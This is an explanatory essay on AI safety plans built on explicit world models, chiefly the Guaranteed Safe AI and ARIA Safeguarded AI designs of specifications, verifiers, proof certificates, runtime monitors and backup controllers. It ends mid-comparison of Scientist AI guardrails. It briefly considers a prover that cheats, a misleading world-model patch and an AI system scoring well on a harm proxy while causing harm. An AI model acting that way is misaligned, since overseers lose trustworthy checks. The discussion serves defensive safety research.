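# AI Safety Plans That Need Learned World Models, and the Case for Funding Long Shots

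## What is an explicit world model, and why would a safety plan need one?

A world model is a description of a system and its surroundings that predicts what follows from an action. One example is the set of equations engineers use to predict how closing a switch will affect a power grid. The idea predates AI research. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. AI researchers have since extended the term to robot controllers, game-playing agents and video generators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

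Some plans for safe AI need a world model that machines largely learn but that people and proof software can still read and check. Developers today mostly establish safety by testing an AI system with questions, or asking skilled users to provoke it, and looking for dangerous answers. Such tests can reveal a fault but cannot show that none remains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that would go further and give a system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is a procedure that establishes whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. If the model is wrong, the proof may not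 hold for the real system. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has launched a programme to try the idea, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind it.

### Why a safety claim needs a model of the world

Engineers can state some useful properties of an AI system using only its inputs and outputs. Adversarial robustness, for example, means that altering a few pixels of an image should not change the label a classifier gives it. Checking this requires only the classifier and the images.

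"Nobody is harmed" is a different sort of statement because it is about events outside the system. If a control system at a chemical plant outputs the command "open valve 3 halfway", whether the command is dangerous depends on what is in the pipe, where the pipe leads and whether someone is working at the far end. As Dalrymple argues, a specification that describes only inputs and outputs cannot express any physical kind of safety. It must also describe events in the environment, which requires a mathematical model of how the environment behaves. The model need not be complete. For the valve, it would have to include pipes, pressures and where staff are, but probably not the price of the product.

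Even a list of forbidden commands relies on a world model, because whoever draws it up has to think through what each command would do. That model is in the person's head, where nobody else can examine it. Test results also depend on unstated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. An engineer may infer a low failure rate, but only for the same conditions. If human drivers become more aggressive around such cars, that rate may no longer apply.

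The same paper uses this point against critics who think the world is too complex to model. It argues that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That seems right, but it does not show that anyone can write those beliefs down accurately enough for a proof to be worth having.

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To check this, a verifier has to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. The verifier cannot make that comparison using a model that records only which events tend to occur together.

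### Prediction and intervention

A structural model represents which things cause which, so it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes. The standard example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days, and that storms come on 80% of those days and 5% of the others. A barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low. Someone who has only the records could suppose either that the low reading causes storms or that low pressure causes both the low reading and the storms. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and their predictions differ only when someone moves the needle by hand.

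| Chance of a storm | "The reading causes storms" | "Pressure causes both" |
|---|---|---|
| Needle observed at low | 80% | 80% |
| Needle observed at high | 5% | 5% |
| Needle fixed at low | 80% | 27.5% |
| Needle fixed at high | 5% | 27.5% |

The 27.5% is the frequency of storms over all days (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.275). If pressure causes storms, moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing a reading and setting it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. P(storm | reading = high) is the chance of a storm given that someone observes a high reading, and P(storm | do(reading = high)) is the chance given that someone sets the reading to high. The two explanations give the same value for the first probability but different values for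 the second.

No number of additional records of the same kind would help. Records from a faulty barometer would help, because on days when the needle was wrong, an observer who also measured the pressure could see whether storms followed the needle or the actual pressure. An experiment would also help. If someone fixed the needle at high for 100 days, the first explanation would predict about 5 storms and the second 27 or 28. The experimenter would have to choose the days without looking at the pressure first, or the old correlation would return.

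The same problem arises with barometers that sometimes err. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in equations. Let Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). The rewritten pair has the same solutions, so it implies the same correlations among X, Y and Z, but Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. If the equations are read as causal claims, the original pair implies that changing Y will change Z, and the rewritten pair implies that it will not.

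This is why structure matters for generalisation, meaning good predictions in situations unlike those in the data. A safety plan has to handle such situations, because a new AI system will do things that nobody in the records did. Suppose the specification allows at most a 10% chance of a storm, and an AI system proposes to fix the needle at high. A verifier that uses the first explanation will validly prove that the chance is 5% and approve the plan, but storms will then come on 27.5% of days. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a similar point about autonomous vehicles. A model may have learned that collisions are associated with poor visibility, but an engineer who has to vouch for the vehicle needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse.

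### Reading a model part by part

An explicit world model is one written in equations, code or a formal language, so that people can read, edit and reason about its parts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a small one, for a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other variables are 0 or 1. With everything connected and the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone ignores the igniter, pours in kerosene and lights a low flame with a match. To predict the result, a reader replaces the second line with "Flame = 1" and keeps the other lines as they are. The gas level stays at 3 and the meat comes out rare. Each line describes one mechanism,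 and an intervention overrides one mechanism without changing the rest.

The model also depends on there being enough oxygen to feed the flame, but none of its lines mention oxygen. People can overlook things even when they write a model down, but an auditor can then go through the list of variables and ask what is missing.

A neural network trained on records of the same grill might predict the meat just as well. Its model would be implicit, spread over many numerical weights, and no single weight would represent the igniter. An auditor could test the whole model's predictions but could not pick out the igniter's part, check it against the manual and correct it. Zou notes that such models often leave out operating assumptions, causal links and limits on uncertainty. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to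 infer safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates.

### Learned, explicit and checkable

A world model can be learned, explicit, or checkable. Discussions of these plans often conflate the three properties, but a model can have any one without the others. A model is learned if a machine derived it from data or experience rather than a person writing it by hand. It is explicit if it consists of readable parts. It is checkable if people or software can test or prove its claims.

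Engineers have written explicit models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists have done so for epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models will work for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, so they expect machines to do much of the modelling. Dalrymple agrees that people cannot hard-code the model's contents. He wants people to design the modelling language, AI systems to help write models in it, and human experts to audit the result.

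Most systems that researchers now call world models are learned but not explicit. The Shanghai team treats the central task as compressing huge quantities of raw video into a compact internal representation. That representation need not have parts that a person could name. Outsiders can still check the model in a weak sense by testing its predictions.

Even an explicit model can be almost impossible to prove anything about. The basic laws of physics are an extreme case. They are written down, and physicists have tested them thoroughly, but deriving the behaviour of a whole machine from them would take an immense amount of computation.

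Researchers disagree about how explicit the model has to be. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes the strictest position, arguing that nobody can prove useful properties of a world model unless it consists of symbolic AI or conventional software, with no neural networks. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) would keep a learned predictive model and have the agent build a symbolic summary alongside it that proof software could work with. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. A learned generator of causal models ranks higher, and people can test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still.

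*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose models have all three properties, though only for small puzzle games. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that reveals neither the rules nor the goal. An AI agent explores a game and writes each guess about it as a short program. The software blocks the next move until every guess fits the recorded moves. The agent then merges overlapping guesses into fewer rules and translates them into Lean, a formal language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. In one game the agent began with eleven separate guesses about four kinds of button and ended with the single rule that every button moves coloured tiles around without changing their colours. Lean confirmed a proof that, under this rule, no sequence of presses, tried or untried, can win a level that needs a yellow tile when the board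 has none.

A second experiment shows that a proof can be valid for a model but wrong about the game itself. The researchers took two levels of another game and set the budget for moves one unit below the minimum needed to win. In all six runs the system produced a valid proof that its model of the level allowed no win within the budget. But in two of them the agent had learned rules that were too restrictive. The proof in one of these runs put the minimum at 20 units when the game allows a win at 19, so with a budget of 19 it would have wrongly ruled out a win. The researchers then told the system only that a win using fewer units was possible, and in both runs it found the bad rule and proved the correct minimum.

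Readable parts seem to help with such repairs. When Pan and colleagues planted one false rule in a model, Claude Opus 5.5 found a move that exposed the error in 16 of 42 runs. Given a list of the rules the proof depended on, it succeeded in 29 of 42. These are deterministic games in which each move has an immediate, visible effect. They have not yet tried the method in settings with chance, delayed effects or richer hidden conditions.

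Dalrymple believes that full success in ARIA's programme would show a viable way to make very powerful AI safe, but he reports that quantitative safety guarantees about deployed systems are "commonly considered either impossible or impracticable". Doubters think they won't work, or would take too long and offer too little value compared with using frontier models directly. If he and the doubters are both right, the plan is a long shot, meaning that it probably will not reach its main goal but would be very valuable if it did. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and a commenter on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology.

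## How would a safety guarantee be built on a learned world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues set conditions for each part of a guaranteed safe AI design: the safety specification, the world model and the verifier. The specification should state how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many outcomes rather than too few. The verifier should produce a quantitative result.

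The paper also formally defines when a system is guaranteed safe. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything the AI system has observed and done so far. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range, such as below 0.0001.

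The definition allows the AI system to be made in any way, so it could be a neural network that nobody understands. An alternative would be to translate the network's policy into readable rules and prove that those are safe, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be harder in many cases. They compare it to chess, where the rules of the game are much simpler than a method of playing it well. The comparison favours their view, though, because the rules of chess are complete and already written down. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that only experience will show which route is easier in a given domain.

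How much a world model must cover varies enormously between applications. If an AI system translates a program between programming languages, the world model only needs to describe which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the system diagnoses patients, the world model has to describe the human body and the outside factors that contribute to disease.

### From no guarantee to proof

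Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications and verifiers, like world models, from least safety to most. The numbers rank options only within a column, so a level 4 world model doesn't correspond to a level 4 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
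| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that scientists wrote | Ordinary language, as a black-box AI system interprets it | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
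| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Estimate that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | As level 6, but looking first where failures seem likely |
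| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Upper limit on the probability of failure that must hold if the model is right |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Machines could produce a world model at level 2 or 3 in a couple of ways. A language model could write probabilistic programs (programs that include random choices) for experts to read. Or a learning system could consider many theories at once and weight each by how well it accounts for the data. The second method is meant to keep the model from being confidently wrong in new situations, as learned models often are. If several theories fit the data but disagree about a new situation, their disagreement is a sign that a prediction there may be wrong. Weighing the theories exactly takes too much computation, so the paper proposes training neural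 networks to approximate it.

Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. A single system can also model some things more rigorously than others, such as its sensors much more rigorously than the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good enough world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if a system can do that, the world must be predictable enough to model. This seems right, but the dangerous system's model could be accurate without being readable, and the design needs a model that people can also audit.

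Engineers already routinely write level 3 specifications, such as a requirement that a drone stay inside a safe region. Open-ended tasks are much harder to specify. To formalise "this chatbot never gives harmful advice", someone would need a detailed model of what happens after people follow the advice, and would also have to settle borderline cases of harm. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until an AI system optimises for it, after which the system can score well on the stand-in and still cause harm. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because several sets of preferences usually fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

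It sometimes helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than of its components. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but an engineer can formally require that the car doesn't hit anyone. The paper also requires a specification that the system can satisfy completely. An AI system that has to keep a risk below a limit can stop once it has done so, whereas one that maximises a score always has a reason to keep raising it.

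Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need verifiers at level 8 or above. But in a later revision of ARIA's programme thesis, Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and accepted verifiers from level 7 upwards, including estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. At level 7, nobody knows how much a search has missed when it stops. The result may still be much better than ordinary testing, but calling it a "guarantee" overstates it.

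### Two rules for deciding whether to deploy

Dalrymple contrasts two rules for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release. Under the testing rule, which resembles current practice, evaluators ask the system a finite set of questions and sample its answers. The developer releases the system if the average rate of unsafe answers is at most some percentage p.

Under the guarantee rule, the developer defines a set of plausible starting conditions for the place where the system will operate, and deploys the system only if the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p for every condition in the set. Unlike the testing rule, which covers single answers, this rule covers a whole course of events.

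Suppose p is 1% and a system meets 1,000 kinds of situation equally often. It behaves safely in 995 of them and always fails in the other five. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, so it passes the testing rule. It doesn't pass the guarantee rule, because its failure rate is 100% in five kinds of situation. This matters most with hostile users, who can make the system fail every time once they find one of the five.

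Establishing the guarantee rule takes a proof, because the family of conditions can be infinite and nobody could try them all. The modellers must also judge which conditions are plausible, and the proof does not cover any they leave out.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

To apply the guarantee rule, the developer needs a formal account of "unsafe". In words, the do-nothing comparison that Dalrymple proposes is:

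P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller, but would not have if the controller had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The probability covers everything the world model leaves to chance, such as the weather and equipment faults. For each way those unknowns could turn out, the verifier has to work out two histories, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant. If lightning injures a worker in both histories, the injury doesn't count towards the limit. If the AI opens a valve and burns a worker who would otherwise have been unharmed, the injury counts. An injury also counts if the AI diverts a leak from one worker onto another, even though the number of injuries is the same, because the formula compares each person's outcomes in the two histories and doesn't let benefits to one person offset harm to another.

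The formula has consequences that stakeholders might not want. It limits the probability that anyone is harmed, so an accident that injures a thousand people counts the same as one that injures a single person. It doesn't require the AI system to prevent harm that would have happened anyway. The limit also applies to each deployment separately, so if operators ran 10,000 independent deployments that were each just inside the limit, they should expect about one to cause such a harm.

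"Doing nothing" is also a strange baseline for a system that replaces an existing one. If a power grid's controller did nothing, there would probably be a blackout. An AI controller could then cause a blackout without breaking the limit, because the same people would have been harmed if it had done nothing. A better baseline might be the controller that the AI replaced.

An appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues suggests a definition that avoids some of this. It gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for what people in that situation can normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better one. For example, if the default is normal medical treatment, an AI system that withheld treatment would cause harm even though it had done nothing. Somebody still has to choose the default,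 and the appendix calls putting the definition into a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### The gatekeeper workflow

The first ARIA thesis combines these parts in a workflow that Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper. An AI system is allowed to act only if somebody has proved that its behaviour meets the specification. One application he suggests is balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, where the steps might go as follows.

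1. **AI systems propose changes to the world model.** Developers take copies of a pretrained frontier model and fine-tune them for different jobs. One might interview grid engineers, another might read scientific papers and a third might fit models to measurements. Each proposes "patches", which are changes to a shared mathematical model. A patch might add a town's new rooftop solar panels.
2. **People audit the patches.** Specialists review every patch, much as programmers review each other's code, and a version control system records what changed.
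3. **Stakeholders set the specification.** Groups of people deliberate about the risks and benefits with help from another copy of the AI model. They might agree on the highest acceptable probability of a blackout.
4. **Developers train a controller.** They adapt a frontier model with a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, so that it performs well and is also easy to verify. This may involve shrinking the network.
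5. **An AI system searches for a proof.** It tries to show that the controller stays within the limit in every modelled condition, and it writes the result as a proof certificate.
6. **A trusted program checks the certificate.** If the certificate fails, the program returns an error message or an example of a condition in which the controller breaks the specification. Developers can add that example to the training data and try again.
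7. **A runtime monitor watches the deployed system.** If something goes wrong, it can hand control to a simpler backup controller.

A proof certificate is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a few seconds. Checking a formal proof is similarly mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to do it. People then only have to understand the checker, without understanding the proof or trusting the AI system that found it. Dalrymple's later revision of the thesis also allows a weaker certificate, the record of a randomised calculation. The checker then confirms that the calculation followed its rules and took its random numbers from a public source, so that an AI system can't choose convenient ones.

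Dalrymple would limit the AI systems that help write the world model and specification to roughly human-level ability, but the proof searcher and the controller could be far more capable than people. If a superhuman prover tries to cheat, its certificate will fail the check. A false but convincing patch to the world model faces no equivalent check, so either a reviewer has to notice the error or data has to contradict it. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, argues in the 2026 version of the thesis that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so these are what people most need to audit. ARIA has since dropped its plan to fund the fine-tuning itself, but the 2026 version keeps the small trusted checker.

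### Credal sets

Modellers will rarely know the exact probability of each event. They may have too little data to choose between estimates, or no sensible way to assign probabilities. In the programme's call for proposals, Dalrymple therefore asks for world models that describe a class of probabilistic models. A system is correct only if the probability of harm stays within the limit for every model in the class.

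A credal set is a simple way to describe such a class. It is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. For example, "the chance of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 40%" describes a credal set. Saying "30%" or "20% and 40% are equally likely" would instead commit the speaker to a single overall probability.

The same approach partly answers the objection that nobody can produce a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a model of human behaviour could hardly be both readable and very accurate, and say that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest that instead of predicting what each person will do, the model should list a set of things someone might do. The verifier then has to show that the system stays safe whichever of them happens.

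The size of the set is hard to choose. If a plant's model allows for workers doing anything, including sabotage, probably no useful controller will pass. If the model leaves out something real workers do, such as propping open a fire door, the proof doesn't cover it.

### A worked example

A tank holds 50 units of liquid and starts with 30. At each step the level rises by one with probability p and otherwise falls by one. The run ends when the tank is empty or when it overflows at 50 units. In this example, an overflow would hurt someone and would not have happened if the controller had done nothing, so the overflow risk has to be below 1 in 10,000.

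Suppose engineers watched 400 steps and saw 140 rises, or 35%. To allow for sampling error, they write a model in which p, the probability of a rise, lies between 0.3 and 0.4. This range of probabilities is a credal set. The model gives no value more weight than another, and p may change from one step to the next as long as it stays within the range.

An AI system then searches for a proof and returns this certificate, where x is the level of the tank:

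B(x) = 1.5^(x−50)

B is a sort of danger score. It equals 1 at the point of overflow and shrinks by a third with each unit below that. A rise multiplies B by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so the average value of B after one step is

p × 1.5 × B(x) + (1 − p) × B(x)/1.5 = B(x) × (2/3 + 5p/6)

The last bracket is about 0.92 when p is 0.3 and exactly 1 when p is 0.4, so B does not rise on average for any value of p in the model's range. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

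B never rises on average, so its average final value can't exceed its starting value of 1.5^−20, or about 0.0003. B ends at 1 if the tank overflows and at a tiny positive number if the tank empties, so its average final value is at least as large as the probability of overflow. The probability of overflow is therefore at most about 0.03%.

Choosing 1.5 as the base takes some insight, but the checker needs only the arithmetic above to verify the certificate. Because the bracket increases with p, the checker only has to try p = 0.4.

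The certificate is valid, but 0.03% is three times the permitted risk, so the gatekeeper would not let the system start at 30. The limit requires 1.5^(x−50) to be below 0.0001, so the highest permitted starting level is 27.

A start at 28 shows what the credal set adds. The overflow risk is about 0.013% if p is 0.4, which is too high, and negligible if p is 0.3. An engineer who thought the two values equally likely would average the two risks, get about 0.007%, and approve the start. The credal set rule requires the limit to hold at both values, so the engineer would have to reject the start.

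The engineers collected their data in dry weather. When it rains, the true value of p is higher.

| True value of p | Overflow risk from 30 | Overflow risk from 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | below 0.00001% | below 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 0.03% | 0.009% |
| 0.45 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 54% |

At p = 0.45, the risk from 30 is about 60 times the proved limit. The risk from 27, a start the gatekeeper would have approved, is about 100 times the permitted level. The proof is still valid, but it covers only p up to 0.4.

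The engineers' error was small, since 0.45 is only slightly outside their range. It had a large effect because B now rises by about 4% per step on average, and a run lasts hundreds of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a related problem. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps, but the model has up to an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The system will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, this lower bound is only about 90%. To support a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 over the same 100 steps, the model would have to be wrong no more than about once in a million steps. The formula gives a worst case, because it counts every model error as a disaster. But it suggests that a very low proved risk means little unless the model is comparably reliable.

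### Monitoring and backup controllers

The design includes checks that continue after deployment. A runtime monitor compares incoming data with the world model, especially the assumptions the proof uses. If the data don't match, the operator can disable the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. The time limit makes the proof easier because it has to cover a shorter period.

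In the tank example, the monitor would have to detect that p is 0.45 when the model allows at most 0.4. This is hard because 100 steps produce about 45 rises when p is 0.45 and about 40 when p is 0.4, and chance alone typically moves the count by about five. The monitor would need several hundred steps to be reasonably sure, and the tank might have overflowed by then.

Some systems, such as a car on a motorway, can't safely have their controller simply switched off. They need a backup controller, which may do the job badly but can bring the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup fewer safety requirements and a world model with weaker assumptions, so that it still works in situations the main model doesn't cover.

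Dalrymple describes one way to combine the two controllers, called the black-box simplex architecture. Before the main controller takes each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup would still be very likely to recover afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately. The previous check has already shown that the backup can recover from the current state, so the system should never reach a state from which it can't. The main controller can be as complicated as its developers like, because the proof does not depend on how it works. However, the verifier has to be fast enough to run before every action.

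Suppose the tank has a drain, and that opening it reduces the chance of a rise to at most 0.2 per step. By the same reasoning as before, the certificate for the drain is 4^(x−50). From a level of 43, the risk of overflow with the drain open is at most 4^−7, or 1 in 16,384, which is within the limit. From 44, the bound is 1 in 4,096, which exceeds the limit. The main controller can therefore run the tank while the level is 42 or lower. If the level reaches 43, the backup opens the drain and leaves it open until the tank is empty.

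With this arrangement, starting at 30 meets the limit even if the true value of p is 0.45 or 0.5. The tank can't overflow without first passing 43, and from there the drain keeps the risk below 1 in 10,000. The engineers no longer have to be right about p while the main controller is running, but they do have to be right about the drain and the level sensor. If the drain is blocked and p is 0.45, the risk of overflow from 30 is 1.8% again.

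## Which research agendas depend on such models, and how do they differ?

The model of the storage tank needed only a level and a range of probabilities. A model of a power grid needs far more, but engineers can still list what matters, such as generators, lines, demand and weather. Such a model is bounded because it covers one system and a limited set of actions. Other research agendas need a broad model that could be used to evaluate any action by a very capable AI system, including actions nobody has thought of yet.

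A bounded model is enough only while the AI system's influence stays within the model's bounds. If a grid controller can only set generator outputs, a model of the grid covers nearly all its effects. If it also writes messages to engineers, it could affect the grid by persuading them to act, and the model would have to include how people respond to messages. With a broad model, the AI system wouldn't need such tight limits, but the model would have to describe people, economies and living things.

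### From a model of the world to models of single systems

In 2022 Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, published a broad first version of his plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The design separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, has a similar separation, but people can't read its model.

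In the Open Agency Architecture, AI services would draft a layered causal model from scientific data, and people would review the drafts. Other services would help people state their preferences in the model's formal language. The model would be a credal set (a set of probability distributions), and during training a verified simulator would show the planner the worst outcomes the set allows. A "bargaining solver" would then choose a policy as a compromise between stakeholders, who would decide together whether to deploy it. The policy might run for decades and build planetary-scale infrastructure.

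The model had to be broad because Dalrymple wanted the AI system to end the period in which some other AI could cause a catastrophe. One of the proposal's hypotheses is that people could fully understand a model good enough for this. A reader's summary in the comments illustrates the difficulty with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The model would have to cover quantum chemistry as well as strawberries and plates. If a plan had a harmful side effect, at least one world in the credal set would have to reveal it, so that nobody could prove the plan safe. The set therefore has to be large enough to expose every harmful plan but small enough that some useful plan still passes.

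In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note saying that Safeguarded AI had largely replaced this draft. The newer programme keeps the basic design but would begin with particular applications, such as balancing an electricity grid. That makes the modelling much easier, though a safe grid controller doesn't stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI elsewhere.

In a May 2023 roadmap for a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, the AI Objectives Institute had already proposed starting small. One of its examples is a public budget, where the possible actions are the ways of dividing a fixed sum among a list of proposals. The first world model would just be a panel of experts' written predictions of what each option would do. Later, language models would write the world model as a probabilistic program or in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems that verification software can analyse. To train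 them, researchers would collect existing formal models, have a language model summarise each one in English, and use the pairs to teach language models to turn summaries into formal models.

Converting a probabilistic program into a PRISM-style model is hard because the program often contains continuous quantities, such as temperature, while the model needs a finite number of states. Each quantity therefore has to be divided into steps, and ten quantities with ten steps each already give ten billion combinations. The AI Objectives Institute thinks cleverer divisions could help but isn't sure they will.

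Vikash Mansinghka's group at MIT develops probabilistic programming languages, including one called Gen. A modeller writes assumptions as a probabilistic program, and inference software works backwards from the data to the hidden causes that probably produced them. People can read the model's structure, while the software estimates the unknown quantities from the data. This method builds world models, but a complete safety plan also needs a specification and a verifier, which somebody still has to supply.

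In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed applying proof mainly to software and hardware. AI tools would translate what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, proof software would check that code against requirements written by people, and the hardware would not run code without a valid proof. Much of the modelling concerns computers, which people designed and can describe precisely, but requirements about harm to people would still need a model of the world beyond the computer.

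### A world model without an agent

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) wants a broad world model with no AI system acting on it. People would study the model as they might study a huge codebase or a physics textbook, looking for knowledge that could reduce the danger from AI, such as a way to reverse-engineer neural networks or make adults more intelligent.

Ruthenis proposes to find the model by compression, using a computer to search for the shortest program that reproduces a large and varied dataset. Describing a pattern once takes less code than repeating it, so the program should contain general concepts, with more specific ones defined in terms of them. If the search measures length in a language people can read, such as Python, Ruthenis expects the result to be readable too. The program might contain unfamiliar concepts, but the shortest way to define them should be a chain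 of short definitions. A large neural network would be a long definition, because the program would have to list every weight.

This approach depends on the world having a structure that people can learn in small steps. As evidence, Ruthenis points out that people already understand bodies and economies by dividing them into parts. This shows that readable summaries can be useful, but not that a readable model could contain everything a powerful AI system knows. Very short programs are also often hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of these difficulties and thinks practical adjustments will deal with them.

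Ruthenis leaves open how the compression would work and divides the task into three subproblems. The first is to learn a high-level concept from low-level data, and he considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise known concepts in new places, as when a news site's front page describes different events each day. He has ideas about this but no formal version. The third is to divide raw data into samples that a learner can use, and he says in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* that he has done little work on it. The third matters because the first two depend on each other. A learner needs matching samples to find a concept, but it needs to know some concepts before it can match the samples. His optimistic estimate for the whole agenda is three to five years, which is hard to believe given how little he has done on the third subproblem.

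Scientist AI also relies on a broad model that isn't an agent, but people would mostly ask it questions rather than read it.

| Agenda | How much it models | Form of the model | Who or what builds it | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | Enough of the world to plan action on a global scale | Layered causal models with credal sets | AI services draft it and people review it | A policy, by proof |
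| Safeguarded AI | One application at a time | Shared mathematical model | AI systems propose changes and people audit them | A controller, by proof certificate |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Mainly software and hardware | Code and formal logic | AI tools translate trained networks | Code and the machine running it, by proof |
| Probabilistic programming | Usually one system or decision | Code with random choices | People or AI write the code and data determine the unknowns | Mainly predictions, against data |
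| Scientist AI | Anything that true-or-false statements can describe | Neural network that gives probabilities for statements | Training on labelled text and measurements | Each answer or action, by estimated risk |
| Standalone world models | Whatever a very large dataset describes | Readable symbolic program | A compression process that nobody has designed yet | The model itself, by people reading it |

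### Scientist AI and the harm bound

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived Scientist AI, and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is developing it. The system is meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. The plan is to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

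Such a system could serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI system's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. It would weigh many theories of the world at once, as Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest. Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior. When new data arrive, the system multiplies each weight by the probability the theory gave to those data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are called the posterior.

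In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how a guardrail should use these weights when nobody knows which theory is true. Suppose four theories remain and they disagree about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

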